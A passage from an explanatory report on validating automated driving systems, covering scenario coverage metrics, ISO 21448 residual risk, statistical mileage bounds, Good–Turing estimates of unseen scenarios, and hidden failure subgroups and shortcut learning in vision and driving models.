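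The lower figure of 2.62% is more useful than 3.36%, since most of the combinations removed from the count were not dangerous. But Stefani and colleagues' claim that their reduction discards nothing relevant to safety seems too strong. If two aircraft are moving apart and the system wrongly tells one of them to reverse direction, that instruction could create the conflict the system is supposed to prevent. Testers who have removed such encounters from the count have no reason to look for this error.

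### Weighting by probability

At the crossing, a dry day and a night of heavy rain each fill one cell of the grid, although one is far more common. Weissensteiner and Stettinger (2024), in *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles*, build on a method from 2023 that weights each test by how often its conditions occur. They start with a probability density $f_X$ for each variable, estimated from recorded traffic for instance. A test value that represents the interval from $a$ to $b$ contributes the area under the curve between those points:

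$$\Pr(a \le X \le b) = \int_a^b f_X(x)\,dx$$

Suppose 5% of encounters at the crossing happen on an unlit street, 1% happen in heavy rain, and the two conditions are independent. They occur together in 0.05% of encounters. Testers who cover every other combination of light and rain have covered 15 of 16, or 93.75%. Weighted by probability, their coverage is 99.95%. The weighted figure better describes an average trip, but it barely shows that the most difficult conditions were left out.

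*Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* points out that dividing the scenario space by probability assumes that a scenario's probability reflects its relevance to the safety argument. Analysts who divide the space this way may discard rare but critical combinations before testing begins.

The choice of threshold raises the same problem. Weissensteiner and Stettinger suggest 99.73% as a possible requirement, which is the share of a normal distribution within three standard deviations of the mean. The remaining 0.27% is 27 encounters in every 10,000. If a car failed in just one of those 27, its failure rate would be one in 10,000, the same rate that took a million plain simulation runs to estimate.

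### The error inside a bin

A single test has to represent every case in its bin. Suppose testers divide the distance at which the pedestrian appears into bins ten metres wide, and test the bin from 20 to 30 metres at its midpoint. A car travelling at 50 km/h on a wet road reacts in 0.3 seconds and stops after about 23.5 metres. It passes the test at 25 metres because it stops more than the required metre short of the pedestrian, but it would fail at any distance between 20 and 24.5 metres. The whole bin counts as covered, although the car fails in nearly half of it. With bins five metres wide, a test at 22.5 metres would have found the failure.

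Weissensteiner and Stettinger use variance to measure how coarse the bins are. The total variance of a variable splits into two parts:

$$V_{\text{total}} = W + B$$

$W$ is the average variance within the bins, and $B$ is the variance between their centres. If the pedestrian is equally likely to appear at any distance from 10 to 50 metres, the total variance is 133 m². With a single bin, $W$ equals the full 133 m². With four equal bins it falls to 8.3 m², and with eight it falls to 2.1 m². Coverage is 100% in all three cases, so two manufacturers could both claim full coverage even if one had tested far more thoroughly. Weissensteiner and Stettinger want developers to report the variance as well.

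The method chooses test values by k-means clustering, which groups nearby values around centres to make $W$ small. A demonstration used two scenarios at a junction, with densities estimated from recorded traffic. The method needed 83.23% fewer tests in one scenario and 75.89% fewer in the other than treating all values as equally likely, for the same probability-weighted average variance. Much of that reduction depends on spacing tests more widely among values that are rare in traffic.

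Variance is also a weak measure of risk, as Weissensteiner and Stettinger acknowledge. It depends on the width of a bin and the spread of traffic within it, but not on where the car starts to fail. A narrow bin can contain the distance at which the car no longer has room to stop, while the car may be able to stop in time from any distance in a wide one. Stefani and colleagues propose making bins narrower where a variable has more influence on safety, but in their own demonstration they kept the bins for each variable equal in width.

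### Automated coverage assessment

Testers have to label recorded driving before they can calculate its coverage. A person needs 10 to 15 minutes to label each short scene, according to *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, from Stanford and the self-driving company Nuro, built a program to label 90,000 scenes from Nuro's vehicles. It marks which of 68 types of conflict each scene contains, using a list from a large US study of human drivers.

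SCOUT is a small model trained on labels from a much larger one that interprets images and text. The large model was trained on 8,000 of 10,000 labelled scenes and then labelled another 80,000, which were used to train SCOUT. SCOUT uses the numerical summary of the scene that the car's own perception software has already computed, rather than the video, so it takes 7.3 seconds per scene compared with 69.4 for the large model.

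On the 2,000 scenes held back for testing, the large model had an average F1 score of 0.84 and SCOUT had 0.80. F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1. SCOUT's average recall was 0.79, so it missed about a fifth of the conflicts. A mostly automated program had produced the original labels, though the researchers treated them as human ones. The scores therefore measure how closely SCOUT's output matches that program's, and it could match the judgments of careful human reviewers more or less closely.

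Labelling errors are most harmful for rare types of conflict. Suppose the 90,000 scenes contain no head-on conflict of a certain type, and the program wrongly reports one in every 1,000 scenes. The testers will see about 90 examples and consider the type well covered. They can guard against this by watching a few of the scenes given each rare label.

SCOUT's reliance on the car's own perception is harder to correct for. If the perception software doesn't detect a motorcycle, the summary may omit it and SCOUT may miss the conflict too, so the coverage figure would be least reliable in the scenes where the car performs worst.

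### Is the figure worth having?

The main objection to coverage figures is that they always depend on a description that somebody wrote. *SCOUT* cannot report a type of conflict missing from its list, and the crossing grid has no cell for a hesitating child. Standards don't settle what belongs in the description. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that current guidance requires well-defined coverage but leaves the boundaries of the bins to each field's standards or, where none exist, to expert judgement.

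High coverage may also be only loosely related to performance. In *What Did I Learn?*, Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025) used nine simple patterns, such as approaching a junction, to measure how often each kind of scene occurred in a driving model's training data from Singapore. They combined this coverage with a measure of each scene's complexity and compared the resulting score with the model's errors in Boston. Higher scores went with smaller errors, but the correlation was only about −0.1. The study doesn't isolate the effect of coverage, because the score includes complexity, but it suggests that nine patterns are too crude to predict where a model will fail.

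The same study also shows that a written description is useful because comparing it with recordings can reveal what it leaves out. About 1,600 scenes in Boston and 5,500 in Singapore matched none of the nine patterns. One of these scenes showed the car in what appeared to be a car park, which the researchers had not listed.

Coverage can also expose gaps within a description. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) defines 18 traffic patterns and searches for them in 17,000 real scenes from US cities and 2,050 simulated ones. One pattern, in which a vehicle ahead changes lane at a junction and reveals whatever was in front of it, occurred in 8.2% of the real scenes but only 0.3% of the simulated ones. A developer who tested only in that simulation would have almost no evidence about the manoeuvre, but could use the comparison to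 decide which scenarios to add. Stefani and colleagues' software lists every combination of bins missing from the data, which engineers can turn into new tests.

A coverage figure doesn't show that the car behaves safely in the cells it counts, since a single passed test is enough to mark a cell as covered. But it gives an outsider something to check. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes linking every test to the part of the ODD it covers and the malfunctions it could reveal, so that an auditor can trace the evidence. For the crossing, the developer would have to publish the five variables, their values and the rule for counting a combination as covered. An auditor who saw that list could ask why it had no variable for children, an omission that a bare claim of 100% coverage would not reveal.

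## How much can be known about scenarios nobody listed?

An auditor can ask about a missing variable for children because everyone knows that children cross roads. Other gaps are harder to find because neither the developer nor the auditor has come across the situation. Nobody can describe these scenarios in advance, but testers can sometimes estimate how often they will occur.

### The four areas of ISO 21448

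ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), better known as ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car is broken. A faulty camera falls under a different standard, ISO 26262. ISO 21448 applies when the camera works as designed but the car can't make out a pedestrian in heavy rain. Engineers call this kind of weakness a functional insufficiency, and the condition that exposes it a triggering condition.

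Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, give the example of a car behind a truck with plates of ice on its roof. The car's sensors can barely observe the truck's load, so the car doesn't leave extra room and may be hit when the ice falls. The ice on the truck is the triggering condition. Falling ice can also trigger a badly designed swerve that endangers someone in the next lane.

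Analysts sort scenarios by whether they know about them and whether they are hazardous, meaning that they cause hazardous behaviour in this particular car:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: an adult crosses in daylight, in full view | Area 2: heavy rain on an unlit street delays detection of a pedestrian |
| Unknown | Area 4: someone crosses in a carnival costume, and the car stops normally | Area 3: two people carry a large mirror across the road, and the car doesn't detect them |

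An unknown scenario becomes known as soon as somebody writes it down, so the lower row can only give examples that one developer might have missed. SACE's diagram similarly divides scenarios into identified and unidentified. The aim in ISO 21448 is to make the remaining risk from area 3 acceptably small, since nobody can show that the area is empty.

### What developers have to show

Developers first set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk, such as causing no more harm than human drivers do. They then look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and change the design or restrict its use if the risk is too high. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), they must evaluate the risk from known scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. For unknown hazardous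 scenarios, ISO requires validation results and an evaluation of the residual risk.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that developers also need a process for monitoring cars after release, which can include checking whether their estimate of the residual risk was accurate.

*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that ISO 21448 offers 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but sets no numerical limits on it. Putze and colleagues found that the standard's clauses on hazards, triggering conditions and test strategy don't require developers to quantify risk. They also found that the standard never defines "hazardous behaviour", although its definitions of a hazard and a triggering condition both depend on that term. Two companies could therefore follow the standard carefully and still disagree about which scenarios belong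 in area 3.

An annex to the standard does contain a numerical example. It starts from an accepted rate of harm, $A_H$, and works back to the rate at which the car may behave hazardously, $R_{HB}$:

$$R_{HB} = \frac{A_H}{p_1\,p_2\,p_3}$$

Here $p_1$ is the probability that the behaviour occurs where it can do harm, $p_2$ that nobody then prevents the collision, and $p_3$ that the collision causes an injury of the given severity. Suppose a developer accepts one serious injury in 100 million hours and each probability is 0.1. The car may then fail to brake for a pedestrian once in 100,000 hours. To show this with confidence $\alpha$, the developer needs a driving time $\tau$ without any such failure:

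$$\tau = \frac{-\ln(1-\alpha)}{R_{HB}}$$

For 95% confidence, that is about 300,000 hours. Showing the injury rate directly would take 300 million hours without an injury.

The saving depends entirely on the three probabilities, which the annex treats as known from field data. Putze and colleagues object that these probabilities depend on the car. For instance, a car that drives on motorways more often will meet more trucks. Several hazardous behaviours can also lead to the same injury, so the developer has to add up their contributions, which the annex does not do.

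### Testing without a failure

The formula for $\tau$ rests on a short argument. Suppose a car fails in each encounter with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that it gets through $n$ encounters without failing is $(1-p)^n$. Testers choose $n$ so that a car with this failure rate would have only a 5% chance of passing:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

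The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. To show with 95% confidence that the car fails in fewer than one encounter in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 encounters without a failure. If it fails once, they need about 47,000 in total.

Testers can sample encounters as they occur in real use, without a list of scenarios. Unlisted scenarios then turn up in proportion to how often they occur. But the result covers only the conditions and the version of the system that the testers sampled. The number of encounters needed also rises quickly as failures become rarer, which is why researchers try to extrapolate rare behaviours in language models from more common ones.

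Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied the bound to road deaths. They treated each mile as a trial and used the US rate for human drivers in 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

$$n \approx \frac{3.00}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and would have to do so without a single death. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test driving alone.

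### The mileage of driverless fleets in 2026

By September 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver, as Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. At the fatality rate RAND used for human drivers, about three people would die over that distance.

Waymo has therefore almost reached RAND's figure, but the mileage alone doesn't show that its cars meet the human death rate. That figure assumes no deaths in any crash involving the fleet, whoever was at fault, because the human rate counts all deaths. With one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles. Waymo also changed its software over those miles. It chose the cities where its cars drive, while the human rate covers the whole country, including rural roads and motorcyclists.

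The evidence on injuries is much stronger, because injuries are more common. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's figure of 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. If that is an 82% reduction, Waymo had about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,030. Chance can't explain a difference that large, so the main question is whether the human figure is a fair comparison for the same streets. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

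### Kinds of encounter seen only once

A method from the codebreaker Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good estimates how much of what a car will meet is new to its developers. The estimate can't be made from crash counts and instead uses the number of kinds of encounter that appear exactly once in the records.

Suppose analysts sort 10,000 encounters into kinds, and 40 kinds appear only once. If they remove one encounter at random, the chance that none of the remaining 9,999 is of the same kind is 40 in 10,000, because only those 40 encounters have no match. The next encounter on the road is in nearly the same position, except that it is compared with 10,000 records instead of 9,999. The chance that it will be of a new kind is therefore about 0.4%.

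The algebra leads to the same answer. If kind $i$ has probability $p_i$, then after $N$ encounters the expected number of kinds seen once, $f_1$, and the probability that the next encounter is new are:

$$E[f_1] = N\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}, \qquad P(\text{new}) = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N}$$

When $N$ is large, the two sums are almost equal, so $P(\text{new}) \approx f_1/N$.

Ecologists use such estimates to work out how many species a survey has missed. *STADS* (2018) applies them to automated software testing, where a "species" might be a distinct behaviour of the program. In a preliminary experiment, the estimates performed well even when the testing tool used earlier results to choose later inputs, which violates the usual assumptions. This result does not show whether they would perform as well on roads.

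The method works only if future conditions match those in the records. If the analysts collected their 10,000 encounters in summer, the 0.4% doesn't apply to a winter when snow covers the markings. Conditions can also change when new kinds of vehicle appear, when a company expands to another city, or when a software update alters the mix of encounters, for example by sending cars along different routes.

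The estimate also requires independent draws, but encounters come in clusters. If a car encounters 30 horses during one parade and none at any other time, horses don't count among the kinds seen once, even though they appeared at only one event. Such clustering makes the estimate too low. Analysts can reduce the problem by counting days instead of encounters. If 60 kinds appeared on only one day each in a 200-day survey, analysts should expect about 0.3 new kinds per day. This method still treats the days as independent, so a week of roadworks would cause a similar problem.

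The estimate depends most of all on how analysts sort the encounters. With ten broad kinds, each seen many times, the estimate is zero. If analysts record every pedestrian's exact path, every encounter is unique and the estimate is 100%. They therefore have to fix the scheme before they count. Otherwise, they may create a new kind whenever something surprises them but leave routine encounters in broad groups, and the number of kinds seen only once will depend on what they noticed as well as on the traffic.

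We can't tell from even a sound estimate which new encounters are dangerous. If 0.4% of encounters were new and the car crashed in one of every 100 of those, there would be one such crash in every 25,000 encounters. If the car handled all of the new encounters safely, they would pose no risk.

### When to stop collecting scenarios

Testers often plot the number of kinds they have found against the number of encounters they have recorded. The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens, which they call saturation. Its expected slope is the chance that the next encounter is of a new kind, which the Good–Turing method estimates. If that chance is 0.4%, testers should expect about four new kinds in the next 1,000 encounters. The curve would look almost flat, but a fleet with a million encounters a day would initially have about 4,000 a day that belonged to no recorded kind.

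*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) proposes a stopping rule based on the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many stickers a collector must buy, in sealed packets, to complete an album. Here the stickers are scenario types, each with its own probability. One hypothetical type that nobody has seen is added, with a small probability $p_{\text{new}}$. A computer draws scenarios at random until every type has appeared, and repeats this many times. The required sample is the number of draws that is enough to complete the set in, say, 95% of repetitions.

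If testers have collected more scenarios than that and found no new type, they conclude that no missing type has a probability of $p_{\text{new}}$ or higher. In one example, 50,000 scenarios were enough to rule out a missing type with a probability of one in 10,000, at 99% confidence. Ruling out a type with a probability of one in 100,000 would have taken about 513,000 scenarios.

Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, applied the rule to German motorway recordings. A neural network sorted the scenarios into 64, 128 or 253 categories. The table shows the samples required for 95% confidence in both studies:

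| Probability of the missing type | 3/p | Hauer, 15 types | Hauer, 45 types | Roßberg, 64 | Roßberg, 128 | Roßberg, 253 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,991 | 3,001 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 29,966 | 30,312 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 332,544 | 333,595 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

Most of these figures are close to 3/p, because waiting for one rare type to appear is the same problem as waiting for one rare failure. The exceptions are in the top row. Roßberg and colleagues conclude that more categories require more data, whereas Hauer and colleagues found that the number of types made no difference.

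The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the number of samples needed depends on the rarest type, whether that type is hypothetical or already known. A category that appears once in Roßberg and colleagues' 9,841 training scenarios has a frequency of about one in 10,000, so 3/p gives nearly 30,000 samples. Hauer and colleagues found the same effect in a made-up city with 30 types, some as rare as one in 10,000. They needed 46,007 samples even when the missing type had a probability of one in 1,000.

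The result can still depend on the choice of categories. For a missing type with a probability of one in 1,000, the 9,841 scenarios are more than enough with 64 categories but far too few with 128. Roßberg and colleagues have no reliable way to choose the right number. They also balanced the data to make staying in lane, changing to the left and changing to the right about equally common, so their category frequencies don't match real traffic.

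Hauer and colleagues also recognise that their calculation assumes independent samples, and that more driving on flat land is unlikely to reveal the scenarios common in mountains. The rule also deals with missing types one at a time. Suppose 10,000 types each have a probability of one in a million. Together they make up 1% of encounters, but each is too rare for a rule set to catch types with a probability of at least one in 10,000. After 50,000 encounters, about 480 of these types would have appeared exactly once, giving a Good–Turing estimate that nearly 1% of future encounters would still be new.

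### When fixing surprises barely helps

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Philip Koopman (2018) uses a similar calculation to argue against relying on road testing to find and fix faults. Suppose a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its developers test it for a billion miles. If there are 100 possible surprises, each occurring once in 100 million miles, the developers see each about ten times and may be able to fix them all.

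If there are instead 100,000 possible surprises, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, the developers see only about 1% of them. Even if they fix every one they see, the average distance between surprises rises only from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. Koopman calls this pattern a heavy tail, because much of the total risk comes from events that are each very rare.

To tell the two cases apart, developers would need to record what kind each surprise was, because the total is about 1,000 in both. With 100 possible kinds of surprise, almost none would appear only once. With 100,000, about 990 would appear only once, and the Good–Turing estimate would be that 99% of future surprises will be new. Developers could use their own records to see which case is closer to the truth, provided they can agree on when two surprises are of the same kind.

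Koopman presented the heavy tail as a possibility, with a question mark on the slide. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) offer some indirect support for it in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*. They found that a power law, in which extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution, fits the variation in both human and automated driving. But they measured how far driving behaviour varies, not how many kinds of surprise exist, so their result doesn't establish which of Koopman's cases applies.

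In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), Koopman adds that many surprises are new combinations of ordinary things. A person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign looks much like a construction worker holding a portable one, but the car must stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. Koopman also warns that retraining may not correct a known fault, so even the assumed 1% improvement is too optimistic.

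Koopman would instead design the car to cope with situations it doesn't recognise. Robotaxi companies already have remote staff who help when a car can't determine what to do. Nobody has to predict the situation, but the car has to detect that it needs help, and learned components tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The staff also need enough time to understand what is happening.

### Measuring the total risk instead

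Developers who combine scenario tests with fleet statistics can argue that they can measure how often surprises occur without listing them all. In Koopman's case with 100,000 possible surprises, a billion miles of driving produces about 1,000. That is enough to estimate the overall rate to within a few percent, even though nearly all future surprises will be new. If the rate is low enough, society might accept it. Koopman also treats the remaining risk as the real question, but thinks robotaxis are easily a decade away from an acceptable level, if they can reach one at all.

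Scenario tests are still necessary because fleet statistics come too late to prevent harm. If a software update introduced a fault that killed one person every 50 million miles on average, the fault would not show up in the fleet's death statistics until someone had died. A scenario test could catch it before release if the relevant scenario was on the list.

A crash rate from past driving may also fail to predict harm from an event that affects many cars at once. Koopman gives the example of a power cut, after which many robotaxis might need remote help at the same time. Millions of uneventful miles provide little evidence about whether there would be enough staff to help them.

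The decision to release a car also comes before it has any service record. One contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, compares this with aviation. Regulators can see afterwards that most large airliners had low accident rates, but when they certify a new type they have to judge whether it will be one of the exceptions.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* also proposes asking how much driving adds to the confidence developers already have from design work and tests. Suppose they are 90% confident that a new car will be involved in 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, and think there is a 10% chance that the figure is 5. After 50 million miles without a death, Bayes' rule raises their confidence in the lower figure to about 99%. RAND's calculation, which uses no earlier evidence, would require 275 million miles to show that the rate is below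 the human one.

Kodiak, which develops self-driving trucks, uses a Bayesian risk assessment in which missing evidence counts against the system. It combines this with a search for difficult scenarios, because testing by mileage alone would take too long.

The benefit of this approach depends on what the developers believed at the start. If the worse possibility had been 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles instead of 5, the same 50 million miles would have raised their confidence only from 90% to about 94%. They would also need a good reason to start at 90%. Before release, most of that confidence has to come from design reviews and scenario tests, which give little direct evidence about scenarios nobody listed.

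## Why can a model fail in a scenario it has passed?

A model can also fail in a listed scenario that it has passed. Suppose the car stops for a pedestrian who steps out at dusk in light rain. Testers repeat the run with the same values for the scenario's variables, but this pedestrian wears a different coat and pushes a bicycle, and the car doesn't stop. Both runs count as the same scenario because no variable describes the coat or the bicycle, but both details change the pixels that the network takes as input.

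### What one passed test stands for

Testers of conventional software also use one test to represent many. They divide the inputs into equivalence classes, groups that the program should treat alike. If a braking controller has one rule for speeds up to 50 km/h and another for higher speeds, a test at 30 km/h can represent the lower range, with extra tests around 50. A tester can check this grouping by reading the code, which shows that 30 and 40 km/h follow the same branch. Testers also know which mistakes programmers tend to make. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) describes how testers list recurring defects, such as division by zero, and pick inputs likely to trigger them.

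A pedestrian detector's output depends on millions of learned numbers, not on a separate branch of code for a case like "pedestrian at dusk". Nobody can tell from those numbers which pictures the detector treats alike. Sahu and Carlan report that mathematical proofs about a network's behaviour are feasible only for small networks of a few thousand neurons. An analyst who defines a scenario category is therefore guessing which features affect the network's output.

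Such a guess can leave out a variable that no doctor would think to list, such as the width of an image file. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* includes an audit of a collection of retinal photographs. All the images of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, came from a source that stored them 1,024 pixels wide, while the images in the other six categories were 512 pixels wide. File width alone was enough to tell correctly whether an image was of diabetic retinopathy in 11,221 of 11,223 cases. A network trained on this collection could score well by recognising traces of the source, then fail on a diseased eye photographed elsewhere.

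### A subgroup without a name

Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians overall but 30% of a subgroup that makes up 2% of them. These might be people carrying something large that hides their outline. In a test with 10,000 pedestrians, the results would be:

| | Pedestrians | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Everyone else | 9,800 | 40 | 0.4% |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

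The detector misses 1% of all pedestrians at the crossing, but it misses 30% of a subgroup distinguished by what they carry. This subgroup makes up 2% of pedestrians, so it accounts for 0.6 percentage points of the 1% miss rate (0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006). The detector still easily meets a requirement to find 93% of pedestrians, and none of the five variables used to describe the crossing covers what people carry.

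Scenario tests are unlikely to reveal the problem. If testers run the 16 tests that cover every pair of values and choose the pedestrian in each at random, there is a 72% chance that nobody from the subgroup appears. Even if someone does, the detector finds that person 70% of the time. If the simulator uses the same pedestrian figure in every run, all 1,024 versions of the scenario will leave the subgroup out.

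The errors themselves are more informative because 60 of the 100 missed pedestrians have something in common, though someone has to identify what it is.

### Hidden subgroups in X-rays

Doctors and computer scientists described this problem in medical imaging before it became a topic in driving. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) calls it hidden stratification. Its first example is a model that detects hip fractures. A radiologist sorted the 643 fractures in the test set by location and appearance. The model found 98.1% of all the fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Only 38 fractures were subtle, so the lower figure reflects about four misses, but these were roughly a third of the model's total.

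A radiologist reviewed the errors of a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The team then labelled the test images by whether a drain was present and compared the model's AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without one. About 80% of the cases had drains, so the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. The model was worse at finding untreated collapsed lungs, which can be fatal.

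Later work supports the finding but also shows that a model may not do worse on a subgroup that seems likely to be weak. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examined mammograms and adjusted for links between patient groups. Architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, made a missed abnormality more likely. Neither race nor breast density was significantly linked to misses, although density affected false alarms. A team that checked only race and density, which hospitals may already have on record, would have overlooked the weakness on distortion. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) makes the same point about medical imaging in general, that the failures that matter don't always match the information developers have.

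### Equal scores, different failures

Even a complete list of weak subgroups would apply to only one trained model. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same data, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the network's starting values. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the standard test did not predict its accuracy on the pixelated images.

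Many different networks fit the training data equally well and score about the same on the standard test, which D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification. Which of these networks the developers get depends partly on chance.

A larger classifier, trained on far more images, did much better on pixelated pictures, averaging 55.5%. But its copies' scores still varied by 1.9 points on low-contrast images, compared with 0.1 on the standard test. The team also found that ten copies of a model for retinal photographs varied more in their scores on images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

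*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulation to estimate how much more evidence it takes to show that one medical imaging model is better than another after accounting for this variation. In driving research, the variation can go unmeasured. The benchmark results in *Auto-JEPA* (2026), for example, come from a single trained version, partly because each full evaluation is expensive.

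### Driving from memory

A driving model can also pass a test without using the information the test is supposed to be about. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, examined NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded scenes in which a model plans the next four seconds of driving. They replaced the camera view of a model called DrivoR with stored information from earlier drives at the same place, which could describe the road but not the current traffic. The model scored 91.1 out of 100, compared with 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither cameras nor stored information.

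The car's initial motion was often a clue to what the model should do. If the recorded driver was already braking for a red light, the model only had to keep braking. It also drove more cautiously in places that were usually busy. So passing a NAVSIM scene with a pedestrian doesn't show that the model responded to the pedestrian. Scores fell much further on Bench2Drive and RealEngine, where the model's actions affect what happens next, which is a good reason to prefer such tests over short recorded scenes.

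Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found that 89.6% of NAVSIM's test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. They split the data again so that training and test scenes came from different locations, then compared models trained on the old and new splits, using the same 7,941 scenes, which were absent from both training sets. Without training drives nearby, the scores of three models that use sensor data fell by 3.4 to 6.1 points, while the score of a model that uses none fell by 1.5. For DiffusionDrive, which had the largest drop, the share of scenes with a score of zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%.

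The difference was larger in places that training drives had covered. DiffusionDrive's gap was 6.9 points where a training drive under the old division had passed within five metres in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere. Models trained under the old division also mapped roads outside the cameras' view, which they could only have learned from earlier drives. A car might therefore pass a left turn on one street and fail a similar turn on another. An analyst describing both turns with the six-layer model has no variable to record whether a training car has been there.

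Löwens and colleagues doubt that memorised locations explain much of these models' performance. When they removed Pittsburgh from the training data, DrivoR's score did not fall on a test that included artificially rendered views. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment on recorded scenes with two other models. Those models lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh, while a model without sensors lost 3.3. Both results can be correct, because the teams used different models and kinds of scene. The evidence of memorisation is strong for recorded scenes. Poh and colleagues trained DiffusionDrive and one other model three times on each data split, and the gap appeared in every comparison, so retraining with another seed would not remove it.

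### Searching for weak subgroups

Automatic slice discovery looks for slices, or groups of test cases, in which a model does unusually badly. One approach groups images by the network's own internal features and compares the groups' error rates. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version. It worked well on the chest X-rays, where 17% of cases in the high-error group had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error group. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, it barely separated the known subgroups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out a general difficulty with using these features, which is that training tends to make networks ignore variation that is irrelevant to the task. An image property that causes errors may therefore leave little trace in them.

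*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) starts from attributes in a description of the operational design domain (ODD), such as age, clothing colour and occlusion. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, labels each person with these attributes. A search program then looks for single attributes and pairs for which the vision model has a high error rate.

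CLIP makes mistakes, which dilute the weak group with people who don't belong in it. Suppose only half the people it assigns to the subgroup in the worked example are really members. The observed miss rate would be:

$$0.5 \times 30\% + 0.5 \times 0.4\% \approx 15\%$$

The researchers check 60 samples of each attribute by hand to estimate how often CLIP's labels are right, then use that estimate to correct the error rates. The correction assumes that the model under test is no more likely to fail on people CLIP mislabels. They find that this is not always true, and a dark or blurred image could easily mislead both models.

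They tested the method on 202,599 portraits of celebrities, using a classifier that correctly recognised a person in 94.4% of them. According to the collection's own labels, women wearing hats made up only 1.5% of the images, but the classifier failed on 69% of these, which accounted for about 18% of all its errors. Using CLIP's labels alone, the researchers estimated the failure rate at 38%, and the correction raised the estimate to 61%. They also tried three methods that group images without named attributes, but the results were harder to use. One method put 64% of all the errors into a single group, which gives a developer little idea of what to fix.

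One method looks for groups on which a model does badly, using attributes that somebody has listed. For a pedestrian detector tested on ordinary driving images, the worst group it reported contained 14% of pedestrians and had an error rate of 22%, compared with about 6% overall. If nobody has listed carrying a large object as an attribute, the method can't identify people carrying large objects as a weak group. Methods that don't use named attributes might find that group, but a person would still have to work out what the images had in common.

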